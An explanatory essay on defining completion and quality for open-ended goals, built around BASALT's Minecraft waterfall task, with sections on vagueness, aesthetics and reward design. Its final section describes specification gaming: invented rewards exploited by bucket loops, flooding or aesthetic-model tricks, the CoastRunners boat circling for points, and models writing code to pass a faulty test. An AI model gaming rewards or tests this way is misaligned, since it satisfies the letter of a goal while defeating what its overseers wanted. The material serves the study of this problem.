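# Defining completion for open-ended goals such as "build a beautiful waterfall"

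## The waterfall task and the benchmark it comes from

MakeWaterfall is a test task for AI agents, set in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up, carry and place blocks in a large computer-generated landscape. An agent is a program that pursues a task by choosing actions, here key presses and mouse movements. In the 2022 version, the agent appears on a mountainside and has to "build a beautiful waterfall and then reposition yourself to 'take a scenic picture'" of it. Minecraft has no camera, so the agent presses the Escape key, which ends the attempt, and whatever is on the screen at that moment counts as the picture. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reprints the instruction given to competitors and the time limit of 5 minutes, or 6,000 steps of the game. The agent starts with 20 blocks of cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, a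 stone shovel and one bucket of water, according to the documentation of MineRL, the software that connects agents to Minecraft.

A person told to "build a beautiful waterfall" knows roughly what to do. It is much harder to say how to check the result, because countless waterfalls are possible, some are better than others, and nobody has a test that settles which are beautiful. The task is a small example of an open-ended goal, which many outcomes could satisfy to different degrees, with no agreed test for having met it. MakeWaterfall's designers call such tasks "fuzzy".

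### How an agent attempts the task

The terms for describing an attempt come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trying actions and receiving scores for them. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, here the Minecraft world and the software that passes key presses in and screen images out. At each step, the agent receives an image of what a player would see and chooses its keys and mouse movements, and the game then advances by a twentieth of a second. The five-minute limit is therefore 6,000 steps. An episode is one attempt, from the agent's first step to its last. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent has observed into its next action. Training an agent means adjusting its policy.

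A reward function gives the agent a number for each situation or action. The return is the total of those numbers over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for slightly less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ (the discount factor) is a number a little below 1, often 0.99. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return. In the usual set-up, the reward function is the agent's only description of the task, so whoever writes it must include everything they want.

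A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task, with each image paired with the keys the person pressed at that moment. An agent can learn from demonstrations without a reward function, for example by copying the person's actions.

### The BASALT competitions

MakeWaterfall is one of four tasks in BASALT, the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks. Rohin Shah led its creation with colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-organisers from OpenAI, Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Eastern Finland and AIcrowd, which hosted the contest online. In *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021), the organisers say they want to promote research on agents that use human demonstrations, comparisons or other feedback to learn tasks that nobody can define precisely. According to the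 proposal, Shah was motivated by frustration at the lack of good benchmarks for algorithms that learn from human preferences.

The first competition opened in July 2021 as part of NeurIPS, an annual machine-learning conference, and a second followed in 2022. Milani and colleagues count 358 participants and 271 submissions in the first year, and 446 and 504 in the second. The tasks stayed broadly the same, but some details of the waterfall task changed. In 2021 the agent carried two buckets of water and threw a snowball to take its picture of the waterfall; in 2022 it pressed the Escape key instead. Competitors in 2022 could also start from VPT, an OpenAI model that could already move around a Minecraft world, so they no longer had to train an agent in basic movement first.

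| Task | What the agent has to do (2022) | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Find a cave without digging down from the surface, and end the episode inside it | 3 minutes |
| MakeWaterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it | 5 minutes |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Pen at least two animals of one kind beside a village house, with a gate, without harming the village | 5 minutes |
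| BuildVillageHouse | Build a new house in the style of the village, without harming the village, then turn slowly to show it | 12 minutes |

For each task, competitors received an environment, a short English description and a set of demonstrations, but no reward function. AIcrowd's *Problem Statements*, the official page of the 2021 contest, explains that the people who later compared videos of the agents used the same description.

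Competitors could use almost any method, including writing their own reward function, but they had to compute the reward from what the agent could observe. They could not read block positions from the game's internal records, because a robot in the real world would have no such records. The organisers expected these reward functions to do badly. In the online discussion of *BASALT: A Benchmark for Learning from Human Feedback*, one organiser presented the contest as a test of a common claim among AI safety researchers that reward functions are hard to specify. If the claim is true, it should be possible to find tasks where people are free to specify a reward function and still fail.

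A commenter replied that MakeWaterfall looked simple enough to solve with hand-written rules and no learning, given enough work. The organiser was more worried about hand-written rules than about hand-written rewards, but predicted that the rules would not suffice without a great deal of effort. The results gave the objection some support, since the winning teams of both years scripted parts of their agents' behaviour by hand, though they combined the scripts with networks trained on human data.

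By contrast, agents in MineRL Diamond, a sister competition on the same software, had to obtain a diamond. In Minecraft, this means collecting wood, making tools from it, and using those tools to gather materials for better ones. A program can check whether the player's inventory contains a diamond with one line of code, and it can check every earlier stage too. In a related task, where the agent must go on to make a diamond shovel, MineRL's documentation lists a reward of 1 for a log, 2 for planks and 4 for a stick; the 2022 organisers gave 2,048 for the shovel.

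Diamond entrants also had demonstrations, but they used them to reduce the practice an agent needed on a task whose reward was already fixed. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes BASALT as using human data to replace the reward function altogether.

Getting a diamond is harder than building a waterfall, but success is easier to check. In 2022 one of OpenAI's VPT models obtained diamonds in about 20% of its attempts, which was good for the time. A large waterfall takes only a single bucket of water. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a dataset built from the competitions, reports that the people who recorded demonstrations of MakeWaterfall took 84 seconds on average. So the trouble with the waterfall task is not that a waterfall is hard to build.

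### Why the organisers left out the reward function

Part of the reasoning was that real tasks come without a reward function. People can often describe what they want without knowing how to express it as a formula. Shah and colleagues give the example of summarising an article, where no formula can judge the summary because its quality depends on which details matter in that article. They also imagine a user, Alice, who asks an AI assistant to buy a diamond necklace without realising that she then couldn't pay her rent. A human assistant would probably mention the rent before buying anything. Nobody could list in advance every situation where an assistant should pause like this, so a fixed rule for carrying out instructions would miss some.

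Because the organisers left out the reward function, they could not score agents automatically and relied on human judges instead. Shah explained in the Alignment Newsletter that any program that could evaluate the agents could also serve as a reward function, which would defeat the purpose of the tasks. One reader suggested splitting the waterfall into sub-tasks and checking some of those by program. Shah agreed that Minecraft would allow it, but the organisers had deliberately looked for tasks where it would not work.

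Their other argument was about existing benchmarks. Researchers commonly tested methods for learning goals from people by hiding a game's score from the agent, letting it learn from human feedback, and then counting the points it scored. This test is informative only if an agent would do badly without the feedback. In many standard environments it would not, because the environment itself reveals the goal. Shah's example is Pong, the table-tennis video game, in which a player can do little except return the ball or lose.

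*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) trained agents on 48 Atari games with the score hidden. The agents were rewarded only for surprise, measured by how far off a second network was when it predicted what would follow each action. Many learned to score points anyway. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, a half-demolished wall is harder to predict than a fresh one. Losing the last life brings back the fresh wall, which the agent has seen many times, so the agent learns to keep the ball in play and scores points as a by-product.

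Burda and colleagues' result is more convincing because they removed the signal that an episode had ended, which can "leak information about the true reward function". They note that with the signal left in, a reward of 1 for every step alive and 0 on death is enough for a high score in some games, such as Breakout.

The BASALT proposal slightly overstates these findings when it says that curious agents tend to score highly on Atari. The better version of the curious agent beat an agent pressing random buttons in about 75% of the games, but random play is a weak baseline, and in a few games, such as Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random. The leak exists in many Atari games but is probably small in others.

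The proposal's other, cleaner example comes from *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018). The method trains a network, the discriminator, to tell an expert's moves from the agent's, and rewards the agent for moves that could pass as the expert's. If D is the discriminator's estimated probability that a move came from the expert, the reward is −log(1 − D). Kostrikov and colleagues also tried the method with an untrained discriminator, fixed so that D was 0.5 for every move. The agent then received a reward of log 2, about 0.69, at every step, whatever it did.

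With no demonstrations and a constant reward that carried no information about the task, the agent still scored about 1,000 points on Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot has to travel forward. That is roughly a third of an expert's score, and more than an agent got by copying the expert's recorded moves. A fall ends the episode, so the agent collects more reward by staying upright, and Hopper's own scoring also adds a bonus for every step the robot survives. Shah describes the resulting policy as having learned to stand still.

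In MakeWaterfall, the same trick would give an agent no reason to empty its bucket. An agent with a constant positive reward would do best to avoid danger and not press Escape until the five minutes were up, while one with a constant negative reward would do best to press Escape at once. The starting items hint at the task, since a bucket of water has few uses on a mountainside, but the game doesn't penalise an agent for ignoring the hint. Minecraft suited the organisers because people play it with all sorts of goals, and an agent that merely survives or explores is no closer to one goal than to another.

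### Completion, quality and termination

In some tasks, a single number determines whether the task is done, how well it was done, and when the attempt ends. MineRL's *General Information* describes one such task, Treechop, in which the agent earns 1 point for each log it collects. The episode ends at 64 logs, when the task is complete and can't be done any better.

In the waterfall task, the completion condition is the yes-or-no question of whether the agent has made a waterfall. Quality is how good the waterfall is, which is a matter of degree, and the words "beautiful" and "scenic" make it part of the task. The 2021 proposal told competitors that judges would consider both whether the agent had created a waterfall at all and how pleasing its photograph was. Termination is the event that ends the attempt. The agent may press Escape, die (for example, by falling off a cliff), or run out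 of time.

In the BASALT recordings, both agents and people managed one of these without another. The starter agent that the organisers supplied in 2021 learned to walk up to waterfalls but typically did not make any, so its picture could be charming without meeting the completion condition. In the judgements that Milani and colleagues analysed, the agent from GoUp, the team that won in 2022, created waterfalls at closer to the human rate but fell well short of the human players in choosing a location and taking a good photograph. A count of waterfalls alone would not have shown that shortfall. One human demonstrator finished a waterfall, which may have been lovely, but stood looking at it for three minutes until time ran out and never declared it done.

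The moment the agent stops also affects the quality of its result, because the final frame is its picture of the waterfall. If it presses Escape while facing bare rock, the picture is poor even if the waterfall is good.

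## Reading the task description: what it fixes and what it leaves open

The 2022 description of the waterfall task was 43 words long, and 13 of them were about the Escape key. In the rest, the organisers ask for a beautiful waterfall and a scenic picture of "the same waterfall". An observer can check some of these words against a video. Others are clear in most cases but uncertain in borderline ones, and applying "beautiful" or "scenic" requires an opinion of the result.

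| Words | Kind | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| "build" | Checkable in most cases | How much the agent must add if a waterfall is already there |
| "waterfall" | Vague at the edges | The shortest drop that counts |
| "beautiful" | Evaluative | What makes one waterfall more beautiful than another, and how beautiful is enough |
| "reposition yourself" | Checkable | Whether an agent that already has a good view must still move |
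| "the same waterfall" | Checkable from the whole video | How much of the waterfall must be in the frame |
| "picture" | Checkable | Nothing, since pressing Escape takes it |
| "scenic" | Evaluative | What makes a view scenic, and whether a fine view makes up for a plain waterfall |

Whether someone can check a phrase also depends on what they have seen. The judges watch the full video, so they know where each waterfall came from. AIcrowd warned competitors in 2021 that an agent without memory, which chooses each action from the current image alone, would struggle to tell its own waterfall from a natural one.

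The organisers also published the task in other words, but each version still includes evaluative terms. In the 2021 version, on AIcrowd's *MakeWaterfall* page, the agent has to throw its snowball while facing the waterfall "at a good angle". MineRL's documentation replaces "scenic" with an "aesthetic" picture, a "good location" and a "nice view". These wordings help a little, because competitors can learn from them that both where the agent stands and where the camera points matter, but "good" and "nice" take as much judgement to apply as "scenic".

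Milani and colleagues reproduce the form that the 2022 judges filled in. Two of its questions are factual: whether the player created a waterfall, and whether the video ended with the player looking at a waterfall it had constructed. The judges then compared the two players on several points, including the location of the waterfall and the quality of the picture. The form had no question about which waterfall was more beautiful, although the form for the house task had one about which house was better-looking. A judge who cared about the beauty of the waterfall itself could express that only in the overall choice and the written reason for it.

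### Three awkward waterfalls

Suppose an agent empties its bucket at the edge of a one-block step, and the water drops one block and spreads over the grass. The judge has to decide, yes or no, whether this is a waterfall. A closer look won't help, because the judge can already see how far the water falls and is unsure only whether the word "waterfall" applies to a one-block drop.

Another agent finds a natural waterfall and pours its bucket beside it, doubling the waterfall's width. The new strip would count as a waterfall if it stood alone, which is a reason to say that the agent built one. However, the picture shows a larger waterfall, half of which was already there, and it isn't clear that this is "the same waterfall" the agent built. The case that the agent built it gets weaker as the agent's share shrinks, and there is no obvious point at which the agent is only decorating an existing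 waterfall.

The agent also carries a shovel, so it could dig a channel and send an existing stream over a cliff without using its bucket. This would probably count as building under the competition text, which mentions the bucket only as equipment. MineRL's version includes the words "use your waterbucket", which seem to rule it out.

A third agent builds a fine waterfall and then presses Escape with only the waterfall's left edge in view. The task description is clear enough to assess this agent alone. It built a waterfall and took a picture of it, but the picture is not scenic. It is harder to compare this agent with one that built a modest waterfall and photographed it well, because Shah and colleagues didn't say how much weight to give the waterfall and the picture. Two judges could agree on every fact about both videos and still choose different winners.

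### Vague boundaries and shifting standards

The one-block trickle is a borderline case, and words with borderline cases give rise to an ancient puzzle called the sorites, from the Greek for "heap". Let W(n) mean that water falling n blocks makes a waterfall. Then:

1. W(30) is true.
2. For every n, if W(n) is true, then W(n − 1) is true, since a single block cannot make the difference.
3. Therefore W(1) is true, and so is W(0), which means that a puddle on flat ground is a waterfall.

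The conclusion is absurd, so something is wrong with the second premise. But anyone who denies it has to accept that there is an exact height at which a waterfall stops being a waterfall if it loses one block. Some philosophers accept this and add that nobody can know what that height is. Others hold that truth comes in degrees, and that each block removed makes the claim that it is a waterfall slightly less true. Supervaluationists hold that there are many acceptable places to draw the line, and that a claim is plainly true only if it is true for all of them. A judge can follow the supervaluationists by accepting the clear cases, rejecting the puddle and admitting that the meaning of "waterfall" doesn't settle the cases in between.

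A different problem arises with adjectives whose standard moves with the context. A tall child may be shorter than a short adult. Linguists often express this with a threshold:

x is tall in context c if height(x) ≥ θ(c)

Here θ(c) is the height that counts as tall in context c, for example among six-year-olds. The standard for "beautiful" also depends on context. A waterfall that looks beautiful for five minutes' work with one bucket may look poor beside a landscape that a skilled builder has shaped for weeks, and the organisers never said which comparison they meant.

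The house task handles a shifting standard more successfully. The agent has to build "in the style of the village", and that style depends on the biome, Minecraft's term for a type of terrain such as desert or plains. No brief written standard could cover every style, but the agent can look at the houses around it.

The formula also separates vagueness and context-dependence from a third problem. If "tall" is vague, θ has no exact value even in a fixed context, and θ changes if the context shifts. "Beautiful" also has a problem on the left-hand side of the formula, because there is no agreed measure to replace height.

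The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* explains Immanuel Kant's view that calling something beautiful does more than report what the speaker likes. Kant held that a judgement of taste rests on a feeling of pleasure or displeasure, and is in that sense subjective, but that it also claims to hold for everyone. Someone who calls a waterfall beautiful thinks that others should find it beautiful too, a demand they would not make by saying only that they like it. We can therefore ask a judge for reasons, and a record of the judge's preferences would not settle whether the judge was right.

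### Requirements that nobody stated

Sometimes a clear description causes trouble because the writer left something out. KAIROS, the team that won in 2021, summarised the pen task in one sentence in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (2021). The organisers' full text for 2022, which Milani and colleagues reprint, is about 150 words long. It lists the five kinds of animal the agent may pen and allows the agent to kill any other kind that wanders in.

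The organisers also gave three examples of harming the village: taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers. The first is an obvious shortcut, since the nearest two pigs may already be in someone's pen. A person asking a neighbour to build a pen would hardly think to forbid it, but everybody agrees it was never wanted as soon as someone mentions it. Unstated requirements like this differ from borderline cases, which stay doubtful however long people discuss them.

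AIcrowd's 2021 page for *BuildVillageHouse* has the same ban on harming the village but gives no examples. The examples in the 2022 text make the ban more precise, but the list is not exhaustive, because the organisers introduced it with the words "examples include". It doesn't mention digging up the village path, though most people would call that harm. The organisers also warned that an agent might need to "terraform" the site, or reshape the ground. Levelling a slope beside a house could be preparation or damage, depending on how much of the slope the villagers were using.

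A ban of this kind doesn't specify how much to achieve, either. Milani and colleagues expect an agent that presses keys at random to do badly on every question in the judges' forms except the one about causing the least harm. An agent that achieves almost nothing will usually leave the village as it was.

The organisers also clarified the style requirement, telling competitors that they need not copy a village house exactly and that "slight deviations" interested them more. Without this, an agent might reasonably have treated a perfect copy as the ideal answer. Now it can fail by straying too far from the village's houses or, less seriously, by staying too close, and nobody has said how large a "slight" deviation can be. One part of style, whether the new house uses the same types of block as its neighbours, is easy to check, but a shapeless box could pass that check. The judges' form has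 separate questions about block types, matching the style, and looks, so the organisers evidently did not think the right blocks were enough.

The waterfall task was the only one of the four to which the organisers added no clarifications in 2022, but it still has unstated requirements. An agent might build a cobblestone staircase up the cliff and leave it in the middle of the picture, or cut a green hillside into a bare wall to get a longer drop. The 43-word description doesn't forbid either, but many judges would mark the agent down for them. Shah and colleagues acknowledged that judges might rely on "implicit features that we fail to ask about".

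### Sibley's argument that no list captures "beautiful"

Shah and colleagues designed the BASALT tasks around high-level concepts that a program cannot easily identify. The British philosopher Frank Sibley had made a stronger claim about some of these concepts, arguing in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) that even a person who has a full description of an object cannot work out from it that the object is graceful or delicate. According to the encyclopedia entry *Sibley, Frank (1923–1996)*, the article set off a "deluge" of replies and revived the philosophy of art in the English-speaking world.

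Sibley calls a term aesthetic if applying it takes taste or perceptiveness, as with "graceful", "garish" or "beautiful". Anyone with normal senses and intelligence can notice non-aesthetic features, such as that a vase is pale pink or that a waterfall is twenty blocks high.

1. Aesthetic qualities depend on non-aesthetic features. If a waterfall is beautiful, it is so because of such things as its height, the line of the water and the colour of the rock, and one can fairly ask which of them matter.
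2. "Beautiful" has no definition like that of "square". Every square is square for the same reason, four equal sides and four right angles, but beautiful things owe their beauty to very different features.
3. Nor does "beautiful" work like "intelligent". No single ability is necessary for intelligence, but playing chess well can only count in favour of it, and with enough such abilities on the list nobody can deny that a person is intelligent. An aesthetic term has no point of this kind. Someone who hears that a vase is pale pink, gently curved and lightly mottled can still sensibly doubt that it is delicate.
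4. Nor does it work like "contract". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called such concepts defeasible: an offer and an acceptance are enough unless something such as fraud or duress cancels them. With an aesthetic term the doubt survives even when the listener knows that nothing counts against it.
5. More detail would not help. The very shade that makes one painting delicate may spoil another, because the effect comes from the particular combination.
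6. Therefore no list of non-aesthetic features guarantees that something is beautiful.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. Sibley supports it by observing that the features that go with delicacy, such as pale colour, slimness and a lack of sharp contrast, are almost exactly those that go with being insipid. An object can therefore fit a description made up entirely of typically delicate features and be insipid instead of delicate. Something similar seems true of waterfalls, since a great height and a broad sheet of water could make one majestic or make it look like a blue wall.

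Sibley argues mainly from "graceful" and "delicate", and the argument fits "beautiful" slightly less well. In a later paper, *Aesthetic and Non-Aesthetic* (2001), Sibley separates aesthetic judgements from verdicts, which are purely evaluative. A judge who calls a waterfall beautiful may mean little more than that it is very good, which is close to a verdict. This doesn't make checking easier, because the judge would presumably support the verdict by pointing to qualities the argument does cover, such as grace or grandeur.

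Sibley allows that some conditions can rule out an aesthetic term. For example, a painting entirely in pale pastels cannot be garish. The essay *Aesthetic Appraisal* accepts that no descriptive properties are sufficient, but criticises Sibley's talk of "negative" conditions as a source of confusion. Such conditions are still useful to someone checking a waterfall. If the final frame shows only bare rock, the checker can tell without exercising taste that it is not a scenic picture of a waterfall.

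### The objection from shared tastes

People's tastes are not chaotic, which suggests that beauty follows some rules. Psychologists in experimental aesthetics measure what people find pleasing and look for features that predict it. They have found, for example, that people on average prefer curved outlines to sharply angled ones, and that they agree more about natural landscapes than about abstract images. These findings are encouraging for anyone who has to specify what would make a waterfall beautiful.

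Sibley already conceded much of this. He granted that some features count "typically or characteristically" towards a quality, and that there may even be a rule that thinner glassware is more delicate, other things being equal. A sufficiently grim description of a face may justify calling it ugly before seeing it. Sibley also thought that people could learn aesthetic words only because they share natural responses to things like sunsets, the size of mountains and the varied outlines of hills.

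The article describes a hypothetical person who has no taste but exploits these regularities, studying many examples, working out some rules and often saying the right thing. Sibley replies that this person is only guessing, and that a slight change in the object might ruin the calculation at any time. A neural network that predicts people's ratings of pictures is in much the same position.

Sibley and the psychologists can both be right, because they are partly talking about different things. Sibley denies that any list *guarantees* beauty, while the psychologists report what pleases people on average. Rules that work on average are enough for someone who wants to pick ten promising waterfalls from a hundred videos. The missing guarantee matters more when an agent is trying to satisfy the rule itself, because it may then produce a waterfall that satisfies the rule but that people don't find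 beautiful.

A Minecraft world consists of blocks, and a number called a seed determines its landscape, so one can record a waterfall in full. If someone looks at that waterfall and finds it beautiful, an exact copy on the same mountain should be just as beautiful. The record therefore gives a sort of sufficient condition for beauty, but only after someone has judged the original, and it doesn't help on a different mountain. Milani and colleagues list eleven test seeds for the waterfall task, each with its own terrain.

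### Stipulating a standard

The person setting the task could specify a standard. For example, a beautiful waterfall could be one that falls at least twenty blocks into a pool and appears whole in the final frame. Any two observers could then agree on whether an agent had succeeded.

The usual objection to replacing "beautiful" with a standard such as "tall, with a pool" is that it changes the task. One can test this by imagining a waterfall that meets the standard but looks dreadful, perhaps a single thread of water down a wall of dirt. If the person who set the task would reject it, or would add a rule about dirt, the standard was only a proxy for what they wanted. If they would accept it without regret, they have changed the task to building a tall waterfall with a pool, which they are entitled to do.

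The reply is less convincing for the word "waterfall". If the organisers had ruled that a drop of three blocks is enough, they would have chosen one of several acceptable boundaries, much as a legislature does when it sets the voting age at eighteen. Nobody who asked for a waterfall could complain that they got something different. A minimum of thirty blocks would not be acceptable, because it would exclude things that plainly are waterfalls.

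A stipulation can also be justified by its purpose. Shah and colleagues explained in 2021 that the animals in the pen should be a pair that could breed. That purpose makes the rule about two animals of the same kind reasonable, and it helps a judge decide odd cases. People want a beautiful waterfall only to look at, so a judge can go only by how it looks.

A subtler kind of stipulation fixes the judging procedure and leaves the features open, so a waterfall is as beautiful as the judges find it. The competition worked more or less like this. Shah and colleagues were not much worried that judges would overweight unimportant features, because competitors were supposed to aim at what the judges would prefer, whatever the organisers themselves cared about. This is fair for a contest, but it would be a poor definition of beauty on Kant's view, since a person who calls something beautiful can think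 the majority wrong. Shah and colleagues noted a practical version of this problem, which is that outside the contest one would have to make sure that judges' opinions tracked real value.

### Better or worse, with no stopping rule

In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) described a similar difficulty on a larger scale. They contrasted "tame" problems, such as solving an equation, with the "wicked" problems of public policy, such as deciding where to put a motorway. Solutions to wicked problems can be better or worse, but not true or false. Someone solving an equation can tell when they have finished, but a wicked problem has no stopping rule, so the planner could always try to do better and stops because time, money or patience has run out.

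Both points fit the *quality* of a waterfall. An agent could always look for a higher ledge or a better angle, and beauty has no natural stopping point, so the five-minute limit has to end the search. The points fit the completion condition much less well. If the agent never empties its bucket or diverts any water, it has not built a waterfall to any degree.

The reasons behind the theory fit the waterfall even less well. Rittel and Webber were writing about societies in which groups want different things and there is no undisputed public good, whereas a waterfall may have to please only the person who asked for it. They also stressed that planners cannot experiment freely, because a motorway changes people's lives and is hard to undo. An agent that spoils its mountain can start again from the same seed. The waterfall therefore shares one feature of wicked problems, the lack of a natural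 end to improvement, but not most of what makes them so difficult.

Rittel and Webber hold that talk of "optimal solutions" to social problems makes no sense unless one first imposes severe qualifications. Stipulating "the tallest waterfall that an agent can make in five minutes" as the goal does create an optimum, but it discards everything about the waterfall except its height.

Even judgements of "better or worse" may be impossible to justify. *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified* (2009) starts from Sibley's argument and concludes that comparative judgements have no rational basis either. According to the essay, the qualities being compared are incommensurable, meaning that they share no common measure, even in works that are very alike. On this view, if one waterfall is grand and another is delicate, there is no common scale for weighing grandeur against delicacy.

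That is a serious worry when both waterfalls are good, but it has less force when one attempt is at least as good as the other in every respect, since nobody then has to weigh one quality against another. Many comparisons in BASALT were probably of this easier sort. Milani and colleagues quote a judge comparing two players who had both failed the waterfall task. The judge preferred the player who "at least" seemed to know how to move around over the one who could not climb the mountainside, a choice that did not depend on beauty. The harder comparisons will matter more as agents get better at the rest of the task.

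### What a better description can repair

A more careful writer could improve the 43-word task description. They might ask the agent to build a new waterfall, separate from any natural one, with a drop of at least three blocks. They might also ask it to leave no scaffolding in view and to end with the whole waterfall on the screen. They might add that the picture matters more than the waterfall's size, and that judges should compare the result with what a practised player could build in five minutes.

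This version settles all three awkward cases. The trickle and the widened natural waterfall fail, and the fine waterfall with only its left edge in the frame loses to the modest one with a good picture. It also gives a comparison, so "beautiful" can no longer mean anything from a beginner's effort to a masterpiece. However, it excludes a pretty two-block cascade, and it excludes the diverted stream if the stream already fell somewhere else. The writer may not have meant to exclude either.

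Unstated requirements are harder to deal with in advance. The writer mentioned scaffolding because someone imagined an agent leaving it there. The next agent may do something nobody imagined, and the writer will then add another clause, as the organisers did with harm to the village. A general instruction to leave the landscape looking natural would cover more cases than a list, but only if the reader can tell what looks natural.

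The task description needs the word "beautiful" because, without it, a dull three-block waterfall in the middle of the screen would satisfy the description. The writer can explain the word further, but mostly with other aesthetic words. Sibley notes that Johnson's Dictionary defines "handsome" as "beautiful with dignity", which helps only someone who can already recognise beauty and dignity.

Besides the written description, the organisers sent the people who recorded demonstrations a link to an example video. They also gave the judges examples of good attempts and explained why they were good. Sibley describes art critics working in much the same way. They point at a line or a patch of colour, compare the picture with another, and try a metaphor if that fails. He thought that examples were crucial to learning aesthetic words, but that nobody could derive principles from them for deciding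 new cases.

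## Trying to write the goal as a reward function

A programmer who can't define "beautiful" in words might still try to capture it in code as a reward function. Training would then search for the behaviour that scores highest. The four rewards below are invented examples. In them, the programmer, unlike BASALT's competitors, may read the position of every block from the game's internal records.

### Four rewards for a waterfall

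The programmer starts by giving the agent 1 point each time it empties its bucket. Rewarding this early step is useful because an agent that begins by pressing keys at random will almost never produce a waterfall, so it would learn hardly anything from a reward for the finished waterfall alone. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods for writing and revising rewards, describes the trade-off. Rewards for completion alone are often too rare to train on, while the easier rewards that people add may lead the agent to pursue something else.

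In Minecraft, a player can scoop water back up with the empty bucket. The agent can therefore stand on flat ground and pour and scoop repeatedly. If each round takes ten steps, it earns 600 points in five minutes without building a waterfall. Rewarding only the first pour would end the loop, but pouring onto flat grass would still earn as much as pouring over a cliff.

So the programmer rewards the result instead, giving 1 point if the last frame shows falling water. But Minecraft's mountains have natural waterfalls, so the agent can earn the point by walking to one and pressing Escape without emptying its bucket. The organisers' 2021 starter agent behaved in much the same way.

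The next version pays only for falling water that the agent placed, and pays more for a longer drop:

R = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₖ

Here k is the number of one-block-wide columns of the agent's water in the last frame, and h₁ to hₖ are their heights in blocks. Suppose one agent makes a single column that falls 24 blocks and photographs it in the middle of the frame with a valley behind it. The agent earns 24 points.

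Another agent has two buckets, as in the 2021 competition. Shah and colleagues point out that two buckets are enough to get unlimited water, because Minecraft refills a small pool when a player scoops from it. The agent makes such a pool near a 15-block cliff and carries 30 bucketfuls to the edge in 15 trips. At ten seconds a trip, this takes half of its five minutes. Water now covers the whole cliff face, and the agent earns 30 × 15 = 450 points.

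The programmer could try to repair the formula by squaring the heights, which favours tall falls, or by counting only the tallest column:

| Attempt | Sum of heights | Sum of squared heights | Tallest column only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One well-framed fall of 24 blocks | 24 | 576 | 24 |
| Flooded cliff, 30 columns of 15 blocks | 450 | 6,750 | 15 |
| Pole of 20 cobblestones on the 24-block cliff | 44 | 1,936 | 44 |

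Squaring doesn't help, since the flooded cliff still wins easily. If only the tallest column counts, the well-framed fall beats the flooded cliff but loses to an agent that stacks its 20 cobblestones into a pole on the cliff edge and pours water down the outer side. Deducting points for cobblestone in the picture wouldn't stop this, because the agent also has a shovel and can build its pole out of dirt.

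All these formulas ignore how the picture looks, so the programmer finally uses an image-aesthetics model, a neural network that predicts how highly people would rate a photograph. The reward is now the model's score for the last frame. The agent can get a high score by facing away from the waterfall and photographing a sunset. If the programmer also requires some of the agent's water to be in view, the agent can meet that requirement with a thin trickle in the corner of the frame.

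OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) warned that a reward involving a neural network could have "unnatural" regions of high reward that don't correspond to any sensible goal. For example, the agent might find that the network gives a very high score to the view from inside the water, which looks like a blue smear to a person.

### Specification gaming and the boat race

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The best-known example comes from the same OpenAI article, by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points only for hitting targets along the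 route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced.

The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. Its score was still about 20% higher than human players achieved on average, and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

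The score may have been a reasonable measure of human play, since people who start a boat race usually want to finish it. It became misleading when an agent that didn't have that goal tried to maximise it. Similarly, the number of buckets emptied would be a fair sign of effort from a person who had already set out to build a waterfall.

Krakovna and colleagues blame the boat's behaviour partly on poor reward shaping. Shaping means adding rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn, and it can change which behaviour is best. There is a known form of shaping that avoids this, which Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, set out as:

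F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before a step, s′ is the situation after it, γ is the discount factor, and Φ (the potential) is a number that measures progress. Suppose γ is 0.99, and Φ is 1 when the agent's water is out in the world and 0 when it is in the bucket. Pouring earns 0.99. Scooping the water up on the next step earns −1, which becomes −0.99 after discounting, so the loop's total reward is zero.

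This removes the bucket loop, but only because the shaping doesn't change which behaviour is best under the original reward. The programmer still has to supply an original reward under which the best behaviour is making a beautiful waterfall.

Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020, and researchers now study it in language models too. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) includes an easy programming problem with one incorrect test case, used to check whether a model writes code that passes all the test cases anyway.

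Deciding whether the flooded cliff is a case of gaming takes judgement, since some people might love a wall of water. Krakovna and colleagues place bad surprises on the same spectrum as good ones, with no objective way to tell them apart. Their example of a good surprise is Move 37, an unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo that proved pivotal in a game against a human champion. The rules of Go at least determine who won, whereas judging the waterfall requires asking whoever wanted it.

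### Why patching does not end

A reward function ranks every situation the agent can reach, including those the programmer never imagined. If each of 30 places along the cliff edge can be wet or dry, the cliff can end up in 2³⁰, or just over a billion, different states, not counting what the agent builds or where it points the camera. The sum of heights ranks the fully flooded cliff highest. The ranking was fine for a cliff with one or two falls, which is probably what the programmer had pictured.

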